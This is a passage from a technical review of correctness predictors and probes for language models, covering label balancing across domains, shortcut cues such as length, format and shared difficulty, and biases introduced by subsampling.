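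The probes for the other two models did not fully carry over the accuracy from their training data, and neither did all of gpt-oss-20b's probes. Its TriviaQA probe scored 0.09 on SimpleQA, much better than the 0.37 or more from predicting 65%, the model's TriviaQA accuracy, for every question. That probe evidently detected that SimpleQA's questions were harder. The GPQA probe scored 0.76 on SimpleQA, while predicting 67%, the model's GPQA accuracy, for every question would have scored about 0.4. Its outputs on SimpleQA were therefore higher than carrying over the GPQA accuracy could explain.

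Yang and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. The table compares this mixture, on the five datasets outside it, with whichever of the two single-dataset probes did better:

| Test dataset | Olmo: better single | Olmo: mixture | Qwen3: better single | Qwen3: mixture | gpt-oss: better single | gpt-oss: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.089 | 0.071 |
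| MATH-500 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.138 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| AIME | 0.132 | 0.113 | 0.108 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| MMLU | 0.114 | 0.130 | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.107 | 0.082 |
| GPQA | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.168 | 0.151 | 0.126 |

The mixture beat both single-dataset probes in eight of the 15 cases, once by only 0.0001, and did worse than both in five. It always helped on AIME and always did worse than the better single-dataset probe on MATH-500. On TriviaQA and GSM8K, its score was within 0.013 of the score of the probe trained on that dataset alone.

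This mixture had equal domain sizes but apparently not balanced labels. Both training sets contain 7,473 questions, and the paper describes no step that equalises correct and incorrect answers. Olmo's accuracy is 49% on TriviaQA and 93% on GSM8K, so a predictor could still gain from recognising the dataset. The results therefore show that equal sizes don't reliably protect calibration on new datasets. They can't show what balancing labels within each domain would have done, and the mixture also had twice as many training questions as either dataset alone.

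Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that their P(IK) predictor was mostly underconfident on GSM8K when they trained it only on TriviaQA, but overconfident when they added arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA. The extra tasks still improved its Brier score on GSM8K from 0.200 to 0.121 and raised its AUROC. A plausible cause of the overconfidence is that the language model did better on the added arithmetic than on GSM8K's word problems, which look similar. The Brier scores need some caution, because the language model fails most GSM8K problems and a predictor can do well there just by giving low probabilities.

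On LAMBADA, a simpler case, the trivia-trained predictor gave almost every question a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431. Adding LAMBADA to the training set cut the Brier score to 0.108. Fine-tuning on trimmed data probably caused a similar error when it made GPT-4.1-mini underconfident on TruthfulQA.

### When not to balance

If users send the same mixture of questions as the training pool, and the language model's accuracy in each domain stays the same, there is a strong case for leaving the proportions alone. An ideal predictor trained on the natural data outputs the true probability of a correct answer given its input, which achieves the lowest expected Brier score possible from that input. Balancing the data and then correcting the outputs perfectly would give the same probability, but would require discarding examples or adding noisy weights.

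Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' results support this. They tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases between existing ones, in 24 simulated scenarios. None of these methods gave a higher median AUROC than the unbalanced data in any scenario, and undersampling often gave a lower one. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026), a paper on deaths after heart surgery, summarises other studies in which resampling had mixed effects on discrimination and often made risk estimates worse.

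In the tumour study, 20% of the 3,369 women had a malignant tumour, and every model had an AUROC of about 0.79 to 0.80. At a 50% cut-off, the unbalanced models detected only about 30% of malignant tumours. Lowering the cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, raised detection to roughly the same level as balancing did, without distorting the probabilities. The study also measured the net benefit of treating every test-set patient above a given estimated risk, which weighs detected cancers against unnecessary treatment. For the balanced models, it was negative at cut-offs of 30% or higher, which is worse than treating nobody.

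However, each of these studies used a single population, so balancing had no domain shortcut to remove. They are strong evidence against balancing a single dataset for a logistic regression, but much weaker evidence about whether to balance a pool of datasets when the predictor will be used on new ones.

Prior correction is also harder in deployment than on a benchmark, because users don't label their questions with a domain and a service has to guess which base accuracy applies. Suppose a classifier gives a question an 80% chance of coming from a domain with 90% accuracy and a 20% chance of coming from one with 10% accuracy, and the balanced predictor outputs 0.6 for either domain. The best prediction is the weighted average of the two corrected values, 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.77. A predictor trained on natural proportions makes this calculation implicitly.

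Recalibrating can also do slight harm when the base rate has not changed. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies a probe that predicts whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark with a different base rate, the probe's calibration error was 0.81, and its accuracy was 14% with the old cut-off and 87% with one chosen for the new data. Where the base rate already matched, adjusting the probe with the same number of labels made accuracy slightly worse. Deciding whether to recalibrate therefore requires knowing the new base rate, which usually means grading some answers.

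When a language model's accuracy changes in a single domain, a developer can update an unbalanced predictor the same way as a balanced one, by adding one number to its log-odds in that domain. If a new version of the model goes from 50% to 90% accuracy there and the question term stays the same, that number is log 9, or about 2.2.

Regularly grading a small sample from each domain would show when such a change is needed. Afrin and Shihab prove that a predictor's calibration error is at least the difference between its average prediction and the observed accuracy. If the predictions average 50% in a domain where 90% of answers are correct, the calibration error is at least 0.40. A predictor can still be miscalibrated when its average prediction matches the accuracy, because it can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

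## Shortcuts that remain after every domain is balanced

Balancing correct and incorrect answers within each domain makes correctness independent of the domains the developer named. A predictor can still use any other property of a question or answer that predicts correctness.

### Two subjects inside one balanced domain

Suppose a domain contains 1,000 questions from each of two subjects, and the language model gets 80% right in one subject and 20% in the other. Half of the 2,000 answers are correct, so per-domain balancing gives every answer a weight of 1 and changes nothing. A predictor that recognises only the subject outputs 0.8 or 0.2. These are its results on the million pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

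| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier subject | Harder subject | 640,000 | Right |
| Same subject as the incorrect answer | Same subject as the correct answer | 320,000 | Tied |
| Harder subject | Easier subject | 40,000 | Wrong |

The predictor's within-domain AUROC is 0.80, counting ties as half, even though it can't distinguish between questions in the same subject. A developer who checked only within-domain AUROC would wrongly conclude that the predictor can judge individual questions. A lookup like the domain-only baseline, but built from subjects instead of datasets, would reveal the problem.

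Wrong-answer rates vary widely within real datasets. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) split the MATH test questions by the benchmark's five difficulty levels for each of three models. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8% across the 15 combinations of model and difficulty level. Balancing MATH as one domain leaves those differences in place.

### How finely to cut the domains

Balancing each subject separately removes the subject cue, but another cue, such as question length, may remain within each subject. Suppose each subject in the example has equal numbers of short and long questions. In the easier subject, the model gets 95% of the short questions and 65% of the long ones right. In the harder subject, it gets 35% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones right.

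| Unit of balancing | Best AUROC from subject and length inside a unit | Rarer label in the smallest unit | Effective sample size with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | 0.88 | 1,000 answers | 2,000 |
| Subject | 0.73 | 200 answers | 1,280 |
| Subject and length | 0.50 | 25 answers | 630 |

Each cut removes a cue and makes the remaining data noisier. Subsampling can discard even more data. Sagawa and colleagues reduce every combination of label and attribute to the size of the smallest one, which here would leave 200 of the 2,000 answers. Balancing the labels within each unit without equalising the units would keep 800. In MMLU, dividing each of the 57 subjects into three length bands would make 171 units, with about nine questions per unit in Yang and colleagues' training split.

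Even with large samples, domains can be too narrow. If a developer treated every question as its own domain and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts at it, every question would have a success rate of 50%, and a predictor that sees only the question would have nothing left to learn. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes the same dilemma for language datasets, where too little balancing leaves misleading correlations and too much discards meaningful signal.

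A sensible rule is to balance correct-answer rates across properties that identify a question's source, but not across properties that make questions hard. The strictness of a benchmark's graders will not help predict correctness in a new domain, but the number of steps in a problem may well do so. Many properties, including subject, are partly of both kinds, so whether to balance on them depends on where the predictor will be used.

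Balancing may not help even when it targets the right variable. *When More is Less* (2023) trained disease classifiers on data from two hospitals, where the hospital can act as a shortcut much as a domain does. Balancing the disease's frequency across the hospitals often improved results for the worst-served group and made training on both hospitals more likely to beat training on one, but in some cases it didn't help.

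### Wording, answer format and length

A text-only baseline tests whether the words alone predict the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, audited 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a language model's output. Four of the six test collections put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. The baseline measured how similar the wording of the two answers was, without using the language model at all:

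| Collection | Examples per label | AUROC of the text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 250 and 250 | 0.98 |
| Legal (court cases) | 159 and 340 | 0.89 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 250 and 250 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 and 817 | 0.69 |

An answer's wording almost reveals its label in HaluEval, even though the labels are exactly balanced. One probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the language model wrote its own answers. Most self-knowledge predictors judge a model's own answers, so they avoid this particular shortcut.

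The audit's best probes did better on HaluBench, where the answers were freely written, with an AUROC of about 0.91. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give the text baseline's AUROC on HaluBench as 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another, so it is unclear how much of the probes' performance goes beyond wording.

The text classifier of Cencerrado and colleagues is a simple baseline to copy for predictors that see only the question. They turned each question into 3,072 numbers with a text-embedding model and tried both logistic regression and decision trees.

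In another test of wording, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed them after the words "This text discusses", and trained probes on the model's activations for that text. On three factual datasets, these probes kept 54%, 74% and 75% of the original probes' margin above chance in AUROC. They kept 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" hint at difficulty. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, their AUROC fell to about 0.49, roughly chance.

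Those probes used balanced class weights on one dataset at a time, so the topic cue survived per-domain label balancing. This may not be a flaw, because a model's familiarity with a person's name is a good reason to expect a correct answer and is part of what a predictor should detect.

Answer format can also separate right from wrong answers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), removing every problem whose reference answer was yes, no or a letter eliminated 47% of a 4-billion-parameter model's incorrect solutions. If such problems are rarer among the correct solutions, a probe can predict failure from the format alone. The study also used regression to subtract the effects of several properties from a probe's log-odds, including solution length, difficulty, problem source and whether the answer was a number. A developer can then recompute AUROC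 on the residuals.

Answer length is the easiest cue to test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. On 680 answers to GSM8K problems, three measures of answer length had an AUROC of 0.687, and adding token probabilities raised it to 0.731. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.745. Combining the probe with the length and probability features gave 0.797, so the activations contained some information that those features lacked, but simple features could have supplied most of the probe's score.

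*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted success on 444 programming tasks better than chance. To remove this cue, the study used the training data to fit a regression predicting each of 2,560 activations from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained a probe on the remainder. This removes only linear effects of length. It can also remove useful information, because longer tasks may be harder.

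### Difficulty that all models share

Some questions are hard for every language model. A predictor that recognises them is useful, but it may not have learned anything specific to the model whose knowledge it predicts. Balancing each domain does not remove the predictor's ability to recognise these questions.

Bulut built a baseline from facts available before a model starts its answer: the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, five counts taken from the problem's text, and which of two models was answering. Its AUROC was 0.83. Adding 15 signals from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain was −0.05 to 0.17, and the test covered only 17 problems, so it can't rule out a moderate gain. On 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers, a difficulty measure that didn't use the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range reported for published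 probes.

A disagreement test removes most of the difficulty that models share by keeping only questions that one model answers correctly and another gets wrong. Ashuach and colleagues used this test to compare a probe on the target model's activations with the best probe on another model's activations. They trained their probes on all questions and applied the filter only at test time. If they had trained only on disagreements, one model's failure would have perfectly predicted the other's success.

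On factual questions, the model's own activations performed best in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The advantage was roughly 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, so the gain in AUROC itself was smaller. When the test also included a larger model, that gain was between 0.015 and 0.034 across the same nine combinations. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew with depth.

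On MATH, by contrast, the model's own activations did slightly worse than another model's, by 0.004 to 0.011. A likely reason is that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model memorised, while a maths problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which any capable model can represent.

The two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared on trivia had 12 billion parameters each, the same architecture and different training text. Model A saw a high-quality dataset four times. Model B saw it once, mixed with a larger and lower-quality collection of web pages. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA, then compared the predictions on test questions that only one of them answered correctly:

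| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average predicted chance of success | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average predicted chance of success | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave about 6 points more to the questions that only it answered correctly than to those that only the other model answered correctly. General difficulty can't explain this, because if one group were easier, both models should have scored it higher. But each model still predicted failure slightly more often than success on the questions that only it answered correctly.

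The same study then trained each model on the other's record of successes and failures. Model B predicted its own results better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models predicted model A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

Comparing attempts at one question holds the subject, wording and difficulty fixed. This test suits only predictors that can see part of the answer.

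He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 solutions to each question from four models. They trained a linear probe on activations about 15% of the way through each solution and tested it on questions absent from training. These are the average AUROCs over the four models:

| Test set | Attempts at different questions | Attempts at the same question |
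|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the probe's apparent skill came from recognising which questions the model tends to solve.

He and colleagues then trained probes directly on pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question, so recognising the question couldn't help. These probes read activations near the end of the solution and had same-question AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.94. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test set, they beat a probe that read the activations just before the final answer. This comparison favours pair training somewhat, because the other probes learned from a single solution per question. Even so, changing which examples the probes learned to compare helped far more here than reweighting labels within a dataset could.

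Kirin tested an earlier stage, using only the first 48 tokens of attempts at synthetic logic puzzles, where the attempts had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. A fine-tuned language model that read the same tokens did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the signal. The signal was also strongest when the wrong attempt would state its answer sooner than the right one. The probe may therefore have been detecting how soon an answer was coming more than faulty logic. A matching test on GSM8K was inconclusive because the model got 95% of the answers right.

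### The model's own judgement of its answer

Even pairs of answers to the same question leave a cue that depends on the answer. A language model usually rates its right answers as correct and its wrong ones as incorrect, so a probe trained to recognise correct answers may instead learn to recognise answers the model rates as correct.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used maths problems and questions about film actors to separate an answer's correctness from the model's own judgement of it. Lu sampled eight answers per question, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each was correct. The study included only pairs where the model judged both answers confidently. The informative cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted.

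Lu then computed a direction for correctness from the difference between average activations, as Cencerrado and colleagues did, and applied it to the other subject. This method used no information about the model's judgements. In all eight tests, which covered four models and transfer each way between the two subjects, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROC for that mistaken ordering was between 0.567 and 0.874.

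Label imbalance can't explain this result. Each question had one right and one wrong answer in the data, so exactly half the answers were correct for every question, subject and format. Balancing each domain separately could not have made the data more balanced.

Training data can also be balanced on the model's judgement of each answer. Lu's design includes a direction that has the same effect, by taking the difference between right and wrong answers separately among endorsed and rejected answers and then averaging the two. In the new subject, that direction still ranked the conflicting cases worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.167 and 0.441. A direction for the model's judgement transferred better, with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928. Perhaps a yes-or-no judgement captures only part of the model's confidence, so balancing on it leaves the rest unbalanced.

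These results come from deliberately hard cases. In the conflicting cases the model is confidently mistaken about its own answer, so any predictor that relies on the same evidence will fail. Most ordinary answers aren't like this, and a probe that tracks the model's judgement can still have a good overall AUROC, but users most need warnings about confident mistakes. The study also used simple averages instead of trained classifiers, and its models had at most 14 billion parameters.

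Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar problem in question-only predictors. They fine-tuned ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions and tested them on topics absent from training. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, which is how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. The predictor greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

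Arithmetic gave the opposite result, where the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues conclude that predictors learn to track accuracy only near their training data and rely on consistency elsewhere. The held-out arithmetic topics resembled the training topics much more closely than the medical ones did. Grading a larger number of confident mistakes from varied domains would probably help more here than reweighting the answers already collected.

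### Cues that subsampling creates

When correct answers are subsampled at random, the ones kept have the same mix of lengths, topics and formats as the ones discarded, apart from chance. Non-random selection can change that mix and give the predictor a new shortcut.

Balancing a domain can create a shortcut. Suppose a domain has 900 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and half of each group are to short questions, so question length is unrelated to correctness. To balance the domain, a developer keeps the first 100 correct answers in the file, but the file is grouped by source, and 80 of those answers are to short questions. In the balanced set, 62% of the answers to short questions are correct, compared with 29% for long ones. A predictor that uses only question length now has an AUROC of 0.65 on the training data but 0.50 on the original questions.

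Filtering can do the same thing less visibly. Kirin left out answers that a program couldn't parse, about a quarter of the total on the logic puzzles. Most of these answers had run out of tokens on puzzles with longer proofs, so the remaining data leaned towards easier puzzles. On GSM8K, a token limit distorted the labels themselves. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the parseable answers were correct. A balanced sample of the 224-token answers would mostly compare finished answers with unfinished ones.

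Where a developer cuts the text can also reveal the label. To hide the answer from the probe, Kirin ended each solution in the original GSM8K test at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. The position of the cut therefore depended on whether the correct number appeared, which also determined the label.

Random subsampling can still change how a question's other properties relate to each other. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) explains that two unrelated properties become associated in a dataset when both influence which examples enter it. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of questions on familiar and unfamiliar topics, half of them short and half long in each group. The model correctly answers 95% of the short questions and 85% of the long ones on familiar topics, and 85% of the short questions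 and 55% of the long ones on unfamiliar topics. After the whole pool is randomly subsampled to equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, short questions make up 44% of the questions on familiar topics and 38% of those on unfamiliar ones.

This doesn't mislead an ideal predictor, because its log-odds for every question shift by the same constant. It might mislead a small probe, which has to estimate separate effects for two properties that now overlap. Schrouff and colleagues prove more generally that balanced data doesn't necessarily resemble data from a world where the unwanted association never existed.

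A developer can check for the more harmful, non-random kind of selection by training a small classifier to tell the kept correct answers from the discarded ones. If the choice was random, the classifier's AUROC on answers it hasn't seen should be close to 0.5. In the file example, length alone would give 0.67. Redrawing the correct answers at random would fix the problem. If a filter caused the gap instead, the developer needs to restore the filtered questions, raising the token limit or improving the parsing where necessary.
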